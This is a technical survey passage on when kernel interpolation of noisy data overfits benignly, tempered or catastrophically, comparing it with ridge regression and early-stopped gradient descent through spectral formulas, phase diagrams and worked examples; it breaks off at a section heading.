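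If the length scale shrinks more slowly than the spacing, the excess risk still goes to infinity. If it shrinks faster, the error stays bounded, but in the limit it is at least as large as the zero predictor's. If the two shrink in proportion, the error stays bounded but never approaches σ², and with enough noise it exceeds the zero predictor's error. Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether the interpolator can beat the zero predictor in the proportional case when the noise is small.

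The zero predictor has constant excess risk, so it also counts as tempered. Classifying a method as tempered therefore does not show that it has learned anything.

Letting the dimension d grow with the sample size n can help even when the growth is very slow. Medvedev and colleagues give the first example of benign overfitting with a Gaussian kernel in which d grows more slowly than any power of n. In their example, d is 16 when n is 65,536, and 256 when n is about 2×10^19. The variance falls at least as fast as 1/log n. With the slower growth d = log₂ n, they show that interpolation is inconsistent for a class of kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs. All their theorems concern the risk that the formula predicts. They describe the step from this predicted risk to the true risk as well supported but unproved for these kernels.

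### Where eigenfunctions do not behave like Gaussian variables

Applying the formula to a kernel means treating the eigenfunctions' values at a random input as independent Gaussian variables, which they are not. Zhou and colleagues defend the substitution by citing several studies in which the formula's predictions agreed closely with kernel regression on real datasets.

The formula can be checked exactly in one dimension. The Laplace kernel has a = 2 there, so the formula predicts an excess risk of σ². The straight-line calculation in the previous section gave 2σ²/3, which also holds for randomly spaced inputs. The formula therefore correctly predicts a bounded, nonzero excess risk but overestimates it by half. Mallinar and colleagues' simulations on spheres were consistent with an excess risk proportional to 1/d, but they could not tell whether the constant was 1 or somewhat less.

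The Gaussian kernel gives a larger discrepancy. On the regular grid from the previous section, its variance with a fixed length scale tends to σ², so the overfitting is tempered. With independent Gaussian features and the same kind of spectrum, the variance grows without limit. The arrangement of the inputs can therefore change the class of overfitting even when the eigenvalues stay the same.

If the features are independent, they need not be Gaussian for the classification to hold. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* for subgaussian features that are finite in number but several times as numerous as the examples. With power-law eigenvalues, the interpolator's excess risk stays between two positive constants with high probability. With exponentially falling eigenvalues, it grows at least in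 proportion to n. The proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to be of order nλ_n, which independence guarantees.

With dependent features, the smallest eigenvalue can be far lower, and the upper bound fails. Cheng and colleagues computed test errors on inputs from a two-dimensional disk. The Laplace kernel's error levelled off, while that of a neural tangent kernel for a network with one hidden layer kept growing, although they cite earlier work that gives this kernel a power-law spectrum too.

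Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, saw similar growth for a different network kernel on the disk. They also explain that the Gaussian assumption can fail badly. For a Gaussian kernel with normally distributed inputs on a line, each eigenfunction has unit variance, but for a suitable length scale its third moment grows exponentially with its index. High-index eigenfunctions are close to zero at most inputs and very large at a few, so a sample of n inputs may represent them very poorly.

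Barzilai and Shamir's own theorem avoids independence. It requires that the squared lengths of the head and the tail of an input's features stay within a constant factor of their averages, which they show for many common kernels. Their variance bound resembles the one for linear regression, multiplied by the square of a condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the tail's part of the kernel matrix. Independent features keep this ratio bounded. Under the weaker assumption, Barzilai and Shamir can guarantee only that it is at most about n^(a−1), which leads to

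variance ≤ σ²·n^(2(a−1)), up to logarithmic factors.

They call this "nearly tempered" because the bound grows slowly when a is near 1. The bias tends to zero if the true function is smooth enough.

For a kernel with a = 1 + 1/d and n = 1,000, the factor n^(2/d) is 2 in twenty dimensions and 100 in three. The guarantee is therefore close to the tempered prediction in high dimension but nearly uninformative in low dimension, where the simulations also show the worst behaviour. The guarantee is only an upper bound, and the error of the one-dimensional Laplace interpolator is far below it. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that for the Laplace kernel with normally distributed inputs on a line, the test error stayed bounded even though the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix collapsed as n grew. A well-behaved smallest eigenvalue is thus sufficient but not necessary for tempered overfitting.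 They leave open which property of the features distinguishes the Laplace kernel from the network kernel.

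## The case that interpolation can be the best choice

In the cases covered so far, interpolation at best comes close to a well-chosen penalty or stopping time, but in some problems it does better than both. An interpolator already has an implicit ridge penalty. If that penalty is at least as large as the optimal one, adding an explicit penalty or stopping early shrinks the estimate too much.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

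How much ridge the data call for depends on the signal and the noise. Along a direction with sample eigenvalue s, fitting a fraction g gives the coefficient an expected squared error of (1−g)²(θ*_s)² + g²σ²/(ns), which is smallest at

g = s / (s + σ²/(n(θ*_s)²)).

This is the ridge filter with penalty σ²/(n(θ*_s)²). If the squared coefficients average θ̄² in all the strong directions alike, the ideal ridge is therefore about σ²/(nθ̄²). The interpolator brings an implicit ridge of T/n, where T is the sum of the tail eigenvalues. When the tail is spread so finely that it adds little error of its own, the best explicit penalty makes up the difference:

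ρ_best ≈ (σ²/θ̄² − T)/n.

With σ² = 1, θ̄² = 0.2, T = 10 and n = 100, the ideal ridge is 0.05 and the implicit ridge is 0.1, so the best penalty is the difference, −0.05. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) arrives at the same subtraction. Both ridges are divided by n, so more data bring the best penalty closer to zero without changing its sign. The penalty is zero or negative whenever θ̄²T ≥ σ², that is, when the noise is weak compared with the signal and the tail is heavy.

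A negative penalty cancels part of the implicit ridge. Its filter s/(s+ρ) exceeds 1, so the fitted values overshoot the training labels. When the best penalty is strictly negative, interpolation beats every positive penalty but does worse than the best negative one.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) found in experiments on real data that the best penalty can be negative, according to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024). Wu and Xu (2020) then justified this theoretically in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* by computing the exact limiting risk for p > n.

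The simple formula can overstate the case for interpolation when the tail is not so fine. In the earlier worked example, with n = 100, one eigenvalue of 1 and 9,999 of 0.001, it predicts that penalties stop helping once θ*_1² reaches 0.1σ². But the weak directions contribute about half the variance in that example, and a penalty reduces that half too. Under the sharper risk formula, a small penalty helps until θ*_1² reaches about 1.4σ².

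The true coefficients must also be larger, on average, in the strong directions than in the weak ones. If all p coefficients have the same average square θ̄², the weak directions also contain signal worth fitting, and the ideal explicit penalty is σ²/(nθ̄²), which is positive whenever there is noise.

### Training error below the noise level

Even when the best penalty is positive, the best predictor may nearly interpolate. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) study this case in *Memorize to Generalize*. They let p/n tend to a constant γ above 1 and draw θ* at random, with no preferred direction and an expected squared length of 1. They then ask how well an estimator can predict if its average squared training error must be at least a given amount.

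For isotropic inputs, the best estimator is ridge regression with ρ = γσ², and its training error is approximately

σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ).

Any estimator that is linear in the labels and has a training error above a certain multiple of σ⁴ predicts worse than the best one, by at least a constant times its training error. For small σ, this threshold is far below the noise variance σ². If the noise and the prior on θ* are Gaussian, the result extends to essentially all estimators, including nonlinear ones.

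The true coefficients would leave a training error of σ², so it may seem odd that the best estimate leaves less. But with more unknowns than examples, the data cannot separate noise from signal. If 99% of a label's variance is signal, the best guess attributes nearly all of the label to signal. Here is the case γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01:

| Estimator | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0 | 0.5100 |
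| Best ridge penalty | 0.0002 | 0.5096 |
| Ridge penalty that leaves a training error of σ² | 0.01 | 0.521 |

The discrepancy principle would select the last of these, which has the highest excess risk. But half of the signal lies outside the span of the training inputs, which adds 0.5 to the excess risk in every row. Leaving the noise unfitted therefore doubles the rest of the excess risk but raises the total by only 2%.

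Cheng and colleagues extend the result to unequal eigenvalues, provided the ratio of the largest to the smallest stays bounded. They point out that their bounds become vacuous for kernel regression, where the eigenvalues decay towards zero.

### Power-law problems in which one must overfit

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, assume that the eigenvalues decay as λ_i = i^(−a) and the signal's energy follows λ_iθ*_i² = i^(−β), with a > 1 and β between 1 and 2a + 1. They also treat the sharper risk formula as exact. They call overfitting "obligatory" when the best penalty leaves a training error much smaller than the test error and any larger penalty makes predictions worse.

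Their condition follows from that formula, which gives a test error of (B + σ²)/(1 − J), with B = Σ(1−g_i)²λ_iθ*_i² for the signal left unfitted. At zero penalty, raising the total ridge by 1% increases B by (β−1)/a percent and lowers 1/(1−J) by (a−1)/a percent. A penalty therefore cannot help if

(β − 1)B ≥ (a − 1)(B + σ²).

With no noise at all, this requires only β ≥ a, and every power-law signal with finite kernel norm satisfies that, because its β exceeds a + 1. With noise, the condition becomes

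σ²/E_0 ≤ (β − a)/(a(a − 1)),

where E_0 = aB is the interpolator's error on the same problem without noise.

If the condition holds, a penalty can increase the test error. For a = 2 and large n, a penalty that leaves the training error a quarter as large as the test error raises the test error by at least 6%.

But E_0 shrinks like n^(−(β−1)), and the noise level below which interpolation is best shrinks with it. For a = 2, β = 3 and n = 1,000, E_0 is about 0.0000025, so interpolation is best only if the noise variance is below about a millionth of the signal variance. The limit is higher for a rougher function because more of the signal remains unlearned. With a = 1.5 and β = 1.8, it is about 0.25% of the signal variance at n = 1,000 and about 0.001% at n = 1,000,000.

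For any fixed noise variance, the condition therefore fails once n is large enough. Simon and colleagues avoid this by letting the noise shrink in proportion to E_0. They argue that any real experiment has a finite n, and so a finite ratio of noise to unlearned signal, whereas the usual limit makes that ratio infinite and so rules out interpolation in advance. This is a fair point about limits, but it means that overfitting is "obligatory" for a problem only at a given sample size, and can stop being so with more data. They also consider only penalties of zero or more, and note that when the inequality is strict, a negative penalty would generally do better still.

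### A linear rule with random labels

In all these results, interpolation is the best choice only if the noise is weak. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found a case in which it is best even though a fixed share of the labels is pure noise, however large the sample. They use the Rules-and-Facts model, which *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) introduced to study learners that must infer a rule and remember exceptions to it.

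The inputs are random points on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. Each label is the sign of θ*·x with probability 1 − ε, and +1 or −1 at random with probability ε. The random labels are not marked in the data. The sample size n and the dimension d grow with n/d fixed. The test error is the fraction of new inputs for which the sign of the prediction differs from the sign of θ*·x.

The kernel is a smooth function of the inner product, k(x, z) = q(x·z/d). Only two numbers derived from it matter in the limit:

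μ₁² = q′(0), μ⋆² = q(1) − q(0) − q′(0).

Two different random inputs in high dimension are almost orthogonal, so x·z/d is close to zero and q is nearly a straight line there, with slope μ₁². An input compared with itself gives q(1), which lies above that line by μ⋆². Apart from a constant that does not affect the limiting errors, the kernel matrix is therefore close to

μ₁² XXᵀ/d + μ⋆² I.

The learner follows gradient flow without a penalty. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that the test error falls all the way to interpolation exactly when

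μ₁/μ⋆ ≤ c(ε) = [π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

If μ₁/μ⋆ is larger, the test error is lowest at a finite time, so stopping there is strictly better. The boundary does not depend on n/d or on the scale of a random starting point.

With 10% random labels, c is about 1.03, so interpolation is the best point on the path if μ₁ is no more than 3% larger than μ⋆. One can also fix the kernel and vary the noise. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová describe each kernel by an angle whose tangent is μ₁/μ⋆. At an angle of π/5 the ratio is 0.73, and stopping early helps only when more than about 26% of the labels are random. Even then, the contours they plot for the gain run only from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

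### Why the boundary lies there

The term μ⋆²I plays the same part as the narrow spike that Haas and colleagues added to a kernel, so at a new input the interpolator predicts like linear ridge regression with

ρ = (d/n)·μ⋆²/μ₁².

The ideal ridge follows from the labels. A linear function of the inputs can explain a share w = 2(1−ε)²/π of their variance. The rest acts as noise, and it includes both the random labels and the part of a ±1 label that no linear function can reproduce. The d coefficients have an average square of w/d, so the ideal ridge σ²/(nθ̄²) is

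(d/n)·(1−w)/w.

The implicit ridge is large enough when μ⋆²/μ₁² ≥ (1−w)/w, or equivalently when μ₁/μ⋆ ≤ c(ε). This condition does not depend on the sample ratio because the factor d/n cancels. At ε = 0.1, w is 0.52 and (1−w)/w is 0.94.

Under squared error, gradient flow started at zero steadily raises the fitted fraction of every direction towards the interpolator's value. If that value is at or below the ideal fraction, further training always brings the estimate closer to the ideal. Otherwise, the flow eventually passes the ideal, and stopping earlier would have been better.

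Classification error does not depend on the overall size of the prediction, so Boncoraglio and Zdeborová need a more detailed argument. Gradient flow fits the directions with small eigenvalues last. When the implicit ridge is above the ideal, these directions have the least noise per unit of signal in the final predictor, so finishing the fit helps. Finishing hurts when the ridge is below the ideal, because these directions then have the most noise per unit of signal.

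### How the best interpolator compares with tuned ridge

When μ₁/μ⋆ equals c(ε), the implicit ridge is ideal, and the interpolator has lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time. This is a stronger result than interpolation being the best stopping point for a given kernel. Interpolation is also the best stopping point for a kernel whose implicit ridge is too large, even though that kernel shrinks the signal too much.

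If a kernel's implicit ridge is too small, an explicit penalty can supply the rest. Tuned ridge regression then has exactly the ideal filter and matches the best interpolator. Early stopping falls slightly short because no stopping time gives its filter that shape in every direction at once. The best stopped flow is therefore strictly worse than tuned ridge above the boundary, though in the plotted example, which starts at zero, the difference is visible only under magnification. Early stopping did better than ridge on very smooth functions, where ridge saturates, but here the signal has no preferred direction and ridge is the ideal filter.

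The formulas give these test errors for ε = 0.1 and n/d = 2.2. The ReLU and erf kernels correspond to infinitely wide layers of random features with those activation functions.

| Kernel | μ₁/μ⋆ | Interpolation | Best penalty, zero or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit ridge too large | 0.50 | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Matched to the noise | 1.03 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| ReLU | 1.66 | 21.2% | 20.8% |
| erf | 3.25 | 22.1% | 20.8% |

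The matched interpolator predicts no better at new inputs than the ReLU kernel with a tuned penalty, but Farné and colleagues give a reason to prefer it. In their model, the random labels represent facts that a learner should remember, such as the capital of France for a language model. An interpolator recalls all of them, whereas the ReLU and erf kernels with tuned penalties lose some. Among these kernels, only the matched one combines perfect recall with the lowest test error that squared-error training can reach.

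### How special the winning case is

The theory's data are special, since real inputs are not spread evenly over a sphere and few real rules are linear. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that the boundary stays the same for inputs with unequal but bounded eigenvalues, as long as the rule's direction is unrelated to the eigenvectors. They exclude eigenvalues that grow with the dimension and rules aligned with particular eigenvectors, either of which could move the boundary. Simulations with the full Gaussian kernel in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions agreed closely with the theory, but they used data drawn from the model that the theory assumes. The image experiments that prompted the work involve learned features, which the theory does not cover.

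A more serious objection is that the kernel must match the noise. For the Gaussian kernel, the matching length scale is about 0.91√d with 10% random labels and 0.58√d with 50%. Finding it requires knowing ε or testing several values, which is the same work as tuning a penalty. Common kernels such as the ReLU and erf kernels benefit from early stopping at every noise level, because c(ε) never exceeds 1.32. Users must still choose an amount of regularisation, but the result shows that they can build this choice into the kernel without making predictions worse.

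The weaker claim, that early stopping cannot improve a given kernel's predictions, also holds for every Gaussian length scale shorter than the matching one, although the implicit ridge is then too large.

Assuming an ideal stopping time weakened some of the arguments for early stopping, but it strengthens the argument for interpolation. Interpolation at the boundary beats even a stopping time chosen with full knowledge of the test error, and a realistic stopping time would do worse. For the ReLU kernel in the table, perfect stopping could reduce the error by at most 0.4 percentage points. Setting aside a fifth of the examples to choose the stopping time would raise the lowest attainable error from 20.8% to 23.0%, unless one retrained on the full sample afterwards.

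The matched interpolator is also the best only among predictors trained with squared error. In the same setting, Farné and colleagues report an error of 20.3% for a support vector machine, which uses a different loss, with the ReLU kernel and a tuned penalty. The lowest error any method could achieve is 20.1%. As data accumulate, the best possible error falls like d/n but the error from squared-error training falls only like √(d/n), so the relative gap between them widens. To leading order, that slower decline is the same for every kernel and every fixed penalty, including zero, so interpolating makes little difference when there are many examples per dimension.

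## What changes when the input dimension grows with the sample

The theorems against kernel interpolation assume that the input dimension d stays fixed as the sample grows, while most of the theorems in its favour let d grow too. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* (2023) proves a negative result for very wide neural networks in fixed dimension and explains that, because of this difference, the result does not contradict benign overfitting.

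Analyses usually assume that the sample size n grows like a power of the input dimension d, n ≍ d^γ. For a single dataset, γ is ln n / ln d. When d = 100, γ is 1.5 for 1,000 examples and 2 for 10,000.

### One block of eigenvalues for each polynomial degree

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and the kernel is a smooth function of the inner product x·z. The Gaussian kernel qualifies, because on a sphere the distance between two inputs depends only on their inner product. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials, and all those of degree k share one eigenvalue. There are about d^k/k! of them, and the eigenvalue is of order d^(−k). For the Gaussian kernel with length scale 1 in 100 dimensions, the spectrum begins like this, apart from a common factor:

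| Degree | Number of directions | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0.000001 |

The power-law spectra of fixed dimension have no such gaps. With a thousand examples, the sharper risk formula from the linear case gives an implicit ridge of 0.0007, which lies between the linear and quadratic eigenvalues. The interpolator therefore fits 93% of each linear direction but only 12% of each quadratic one. It learns the linear part of the signal and spreads most of the noise thinly over thousands of quadratic and higher directions.

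In general, let l = ⌊γ⌋, the whole part of γ. When γ is not a whole number, the degrees up to l contain about d^l directions, far fewer than n, and degree l+1 alone contains about d^(l+1), far more than n. Putting these two counts into the variance k/n + n/R_k from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives

σ²(d^l/n + n/d^(l+1)) = σ²(d^(l−γ) + d^(γ−l−1)).

Their theorem does not cover this kernel, but *The Phase Diagram of Kernel Interpolation in Large Dimensions* (Zhang, Lu and Lin, 2024) proves that the expression is the exact order of the variance for every γ > 0. When γ is not a whole number, the part of the kernel matrix from degrees above l approaches a multiple of the identity. In the linear case, the same property followed from independence.

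### Why more data can hurt

When γ is a whole number, the variance is of order σ² because one block has about as many directions as there are examples. Liang and Rakhlin (2018) studied the case γ = 1 in *Just Interpolate* and showed that interpolation can still succeed if the inputs vary mainly along a few directions. If only a fraction ε of the d directions carry any variation, their bounds are of order εd/n for the variance and ε for the bias. The implicit ridge in the bound comes from the kernel's curvature, as it did for Boncoraglio and Zdeborová.

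The ridge can be too small or too large. For d = 100 and n = 500, Liang and Rakhlin evaluate the bound for input covariances that decay at different speeds. With fast decay, the variance is 14.3 and the bias is 0.08. With slow decay, they are 0.19 and 1.6. They also ran kernel ridge regression on pairs of MNIST digits, and for nearly every pair the test error was lowest with no penalty. But those labels contain few mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of fitting noise.

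Beyond γ = 1, the variance rises and falls repeatedly. In *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019) derived the upper bound d^l/n + n/d^(l+1) for inputs with independent coordinates. They then computed the variance for 5,000 examples in various dimensions and found peaks where predicted. They argue that a larger sample lets the kernel matrix pick up more complex functions with smaller eigenvalues, which admits more noise.

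With d = 100, the order of the variance is 0.1σ² at n = 1,000 and σ² at n = 10,000, so ten times the data makes the noise ten times as harmful. These orders leave out constants such as the k! in the block sizes. For the Gaussian kernel in the table above, the sharper formula supplies them:

| n | d^l/n + n/d^(l+1) | Variance from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.19σ² |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.44σ² |
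| 40,000 | 0.29 | 0.27σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.41σ² |

The variance only doubles between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. At n = 10,000 the implicit ridge has fallen to 0.00003, and the interpolator fits about 75% of every quadratic direction, including the noise. By n = 100,000 the variance is climbing towards the next peak, because the cubic block has 171,600 directions rather than a million. The variance swings more widely in higher dimensions. With d = 1,000, the formula gives 0.06σ² at 30,000 examples and 0.38σ² at a million.

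Extra data can lower the excess risk even when they raise the variance, because they also let the interpolator fit the quadratic part of the true function. If the true function has no cubic or higher part, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raises the excess risk only when the quadratic part has a mean square below about 0.29σ².

The valleys are deepest near γ = l + 1/2, where the variance is of order σ²d^(−1/2) for every l. In terms of n, this rate is n^(−1/3) in the valley between γ = 1 and 2, n^(−1/5) in the next, and slower in each later valley. If d is fixed, collecting more data moves γ through one valley after another, but the variance never tends to zero. The positive results for growing d are therefore consistent with the negative ones for fixed d.

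### The polynomial barrier

An interpolator with low variance can still have a large error if it misses the signal. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied kernel methods for inputs on the sphere, with kernels that depend only on the inner product. They proved that if the sample size n lies well between d^l and d^(l+1), where d is the input dimension, no such method can do better than the best polynomial of degree l. Any part of the true function above that degree remains as error. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the method learns a linear function, but learning a cubic one takes several hundred thousand examples.

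Ridge regression reaches this limit even as the penalty shrinks to zero, so to leading order, interpolation is as good as any other setting of the kernel. Barzilai and Shamir state the favourable side of this result, that overfitting is benign with any kernel of this type if the true function has no components above degree l.

The barrier comes from the kernel rather than the data. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a two-layer neural network whose number of neurons is proportional to d can closely approximate some quadratic and cubic functions that the corresponding kernels cannot learn from so few examples.

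### Consistent, but no longer optimal

For a finer comparison one needs an assumption about how the signal is distributed over the degrees. The source condition with smoothness r limits the mean square of the degree-k part to order d^(−2rk). At r = 0 it allows signal of any degree, and the barrier applies in full. For r > 0, Zhang and colleagues find that the interpolator's excess risk is of order

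σ²(d^(l−γ) + d^(γ−l−1)) + d^(−2r(l+1)).

Interpolation is therefore consistent whenever r > 0 and γ is not a whole number.

Whether it is also minimax optimal depends on which degrees are worth fitting. Fitting degree k adds variance of order d^k/n and removes a bias of order d^(−2rk), so it is worthwhile only if k ≤ γ/(2r+1). An ideal method stops at the largest such degree, q. Its excess risk is of order d^(q−γ) + d^(−2r(q+1)), which matches the minimax rate. An interpolator must fit every degree up to l, whether or not this reduces the risk, and the noise it puts into degree l+1 adds to its excess risk.

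Comparing the two rates gives the phase diagram of Zhang and colleagues. Interpolation is minimax optimal for

- every r > 0, if γ ≤ 1/2;
- 2r ≤ (γ − l)/l, if γ lies between l and l + 1/2 with l ≥ 1;
- 2r ≤ (l + 1 − γ)/(l + 1), if γ lies between l + 1/2 and l + 1.

Above these thresholds, interpolation is still consistent, but its error shrinks too slowly to be optimal. The threshold is r = 1/4 at γ = 1.5 and never exceeds 1/4 for larger γ. When γ is above 1/2, a function that just meets the standard assumption of a finite kernel norm (r = 1/2) is already too smooth for interpolation to be optimal.

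When d = 100, n = 1,000, σ = 1 and r = 1/2, the linear part of the signal has a mean square of order 1/d = 0.01, but fitting it adds variance of order d/n = 0.1. The best achievable excess risk is of order 0.01, and the interpolator's is of order 0.1.

This example also shows a weakness in the assumption. With r fixed at 1/2, the true function approaches a constant as d grows, because everything above degree 0 shrinks at least as fast as 1/d. The plain average of the training labels then has an excess risk of order 1/n + 1/d, about 0.01 here. For γ above 1/2, this rate is faster than the interpolator's, so the interpolator's consistency does not show that it has learned anything beyond the average. When γ is below 1, interpolation does not improve on the average's rate for any r.

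Interpolation is easier to justify for rougher functions. At γ = 1.5 and r = 1/8, the average has an excess risk of order d^(−1/4), or 0.32 when d = 100. The interpolator has an excess risk of order d^(−1/2), or 0.1, and no method has a better rate.

### Early stopping beats ridge sooner

Gradient flow can stop before it reaches the degrees that are not worth fitting. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* that, with a suitable stopping time, gradient flow attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors for every r > 0 and every γ > 0. Ridge regression attains this rate up to r = 1/2, but for smoother functions it falls short over certain ranges of γ, even with the best penalty. In fixed dimension, this shortfall, called saturation, begins only at r = 1.

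The gaps between blocks explain the earlier onset. Suppose d = 100, n = 10,000, σ = 1 and r = 1, so the only degree worth fitting is the constant, whose eigenvalue is about 1. Ridge regression with penalty ρ has a squared bias of about ρ² in the constant and a variance of order 1/(dnρ²) from the noise it fits in the 100 linear directions. Their sum is smallest at ρ ≈ 0.03, where the excess risk is of order 0.001. Gradient flow stopped at t = 5 has fitted more than 99% of the constant and only about 5% of each linear direction, and its excess risk is of order 0.0001. Interpolation, at γ = 2, has an excess risk of order 1.

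In this example, fitting the average label separately, without a penalty, would remove ridge's disadvantage. This fix fails when the linear block is also worth fitting, but for r = 1 that happens only when n exceeds d³, which is a million examples in 100 dimensions.

The best achievable rate has plateaus where more data bring no improvement until the next polynomial degree is worth fitting. For r = 1/2 and d = 100, the best excess risk stays of order 0.01 from about 100 examples to about 10,000. On such a plateau, early stopping only prevents the extra examples from increasing the risk.

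### Training past the best stopping time

Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods*, followed gradient flow from start to finish and compared it with the same flow on unlimited data. Until the training time t approaches n, the training error, the test error and the unlimited-data error nearly match, and the model learns polynomials of increasing degree. Between t ≈ n and t ≈ d^(l+1), the training error falls to zero while the other two errors stay close to each other and hardly change. After that, only the model with unlimited data keeps improving.

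With d = 100 and n = 1,000, the middle stage would last from about t = 1,000 to t = 10,000. It disappears when n is close to an integer power of d, where the variance also peaks.

These results hold up to errors that vanish as d grows, so when the excess risk tends to zero, they don't show how fast. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the order of the excess risk at every stopping time. If r is at or below the threshold in the phase diagram, the excess risk stays at the minimax order from the best stopping time to interpolation, but if r is above the threshold, the excess risk exceeds that order by a power of d in the last stretch before t reaches n.

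For d = 100, n = 1,000, σ = 1 and r = 1/2, which is above the threshold, their formula gives an excess risk of order 0.01 at t = 10. Training ten times too long, to t = 100, raises the risk to about 0.1. By t = 1,000 it reaches 0.2, where it stays.

Below the threshold, the path can be flat whether or not the model has learned much of the signal. Lu and colleagues give the example γ = 0.9 and 2r = 0.05, where the excess risk is of order d^(−0.05) at every stopping time. In 100 dimensions that is 0.8, so continued training does no harm largely because the model has learned little that it could lose. At γ = 1.5 and r = 1/8, a flat path is more useful, because the model has learned the linear part of the signal and the excess risk stays at order 0.1. Even then, early stopping might lower the error by a constant factor.

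### Beyond the sphere

The exact rates rely on properties of polynomials on a sphere, but in the same 2026 work, Lu and colleagues extend their ridge results, including the case of no penalty, to other input distributions when γ is not a whole number. The extension requires that the eigenvalues form the same blocks, that the low-degree eigenfunctions do not concentrate on a few inputs, and that the high degrees contribute nearly the same amount to k(x, x) for every input x. Inputs with coordinates of ±1 satisfy all three conditions for suitable kernels.

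Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression*, drop the conditions on eigenfunctions. They study kernels that are products of one-dimensional kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel with normally distributed inputs, and find the same blocks, plateaus and saturation of ridge regression. But their theorems assume a penalty much larger than 1/n, the order of the implicit ridge, so they do not cover interpolation.

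All these distributions spread the inputs fairly evenly over d directions. Image pixels do not vary this way, so the number of pixels is a poor guide to an image dataset's γ.

### Kernels that assume more about the problem

A kernel suited to the problem can learn from fewer examples, but fitting noisy data exactly may do more harm to its predictions. Aerni, Milanta, Donhauser and Yang studied this in *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* (2023), using convolutional kernels, which compare two inputs patch by patch. According to Haas and colleagues' summary, smaller patches reduce the error on noiseless data but increase the sensitivity to noise, so only kernels with large patches interpolate harmlessly. The theorem applies to inputs with coordinates of ±1 and, as Zhang and colleagues note, a true function that is a single product of coordinates.

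Patch size affects how sharply the number of terms grows with their degree, as a rough count shows. With 100 coordinates arranged in a ring, a kernel that acts on all of them at once has 100 linear terms, 4,950 products of two coordinates and 161,700 products of three. If the kernel acts on patches of ten neighbours instead, only products within a patch remain, so there are 900 pairs and 3,600 triples. Each block of terms is then only nine or four times the size of the one before, and no sample size is both far above one block and far below the next. Patches make the true function easier to learn if it depends on neighbouring coordinates, but getting the full benefit then requires early stopping or a penalty.

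Some built-in assumptions leave the gaps between blocks open. Ghosh and colleagues also show that kernels that ignore cyclic shifts of the input learn a shift-invariant function of a given degree from about d times fewer examples. Every block above degree 0 shrinks by about the same factor, so successive blocks still differ in size by a factor of order d. Such a kernel should therefore be able to spread the noise as thinly as before with fewer samples.

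## Gradient descent, ridge regression and interpolation compared on the same problem

Minimax rates compare methods by their worst case over a class of problems. Early-stopped gradient descent also does well on individual problems, where the spectrum, signal, noise and sample size are fixed. Up to a constant factor, it is never worse than ridge regression with any nonnegative penalty, and it is sometimes far better. But on the spectra that make overfitting benign, it can do worse than a simpler procedure that uses each training example only once.

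### Gradient flow at time t and ridge at 1/t

Ali and colleagues compared gradient flow at time t with ridge regression at penalty ρ = 1/t. For a direction with sample eigenvalue s, let x = ts. Ridge leaves a fraction 1/(1+x) of the signal unfitted, and gradient flow leaves e^(−x), which is never larger. Ridge fits a fraction x/(1+x) of the noise, and gradient flow fits 1 − e^(−x), which is at most 1.2985 times as large. Variance is proportional to the square of the fitted fraction, so in every direction gradient flow has no more bias than ridge and at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times the variance. Its total error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every point of the path.

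This argument holds for any inputs and any signal, but it covers only the error in the coefficients and at the training inputs. The error at new inputs is harder to bound, because the sample and true eigenvectors differ and the biases along different sample directions can reinforce one another or cancel. Ali and colleagues removed these cross terms by averaging over signals with no preferred direction (an isotropic prior). They proved the 1.69 bound for new inputs only in that average and did not know whether it holds for a fixed signal.

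The worst case occurs only when nearly all the error is noise in directions where s is about 1.8/t, so typical gaps are smaller. In a simulation with 500 examples, 1,000 isotropic features and equal signal and noise variance, the ratio never exceeded 1.22. With fits matched by norm instead of by setting ρ = 1/t, the largest ratio was 1.005.

No such bound holds in the opposite direction, because gradient flow fits the strong directions exponentially fast. At x = 10, ridge's squared bias is already about four million times that of gradient flow.

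Hucker, Reiß and Stark (2025), in *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression*, extend the comparison to conjugate gradients, a faster solver that scikit-learn uses by default for ridge regression with sparse inputs. After k steps, this method has applied the polynomial filter of degree k that best fits the labels. The filter therefore depends on the noise, so the error no longer splits into bias and variance in the usual way. Hucker and colleagues bound the error at each step by a constant times gradient flow's error at a matching time, which depends on the data. Up to that constant, conjugate gradients stopped at its best step is as accurate as gradient flow stopped at its best time. Their main bound is for error at the training inputs, and it carries over to new inputs if the effective rank of the covariance is small compared with n.

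### Any ridge penalty, up to a constant

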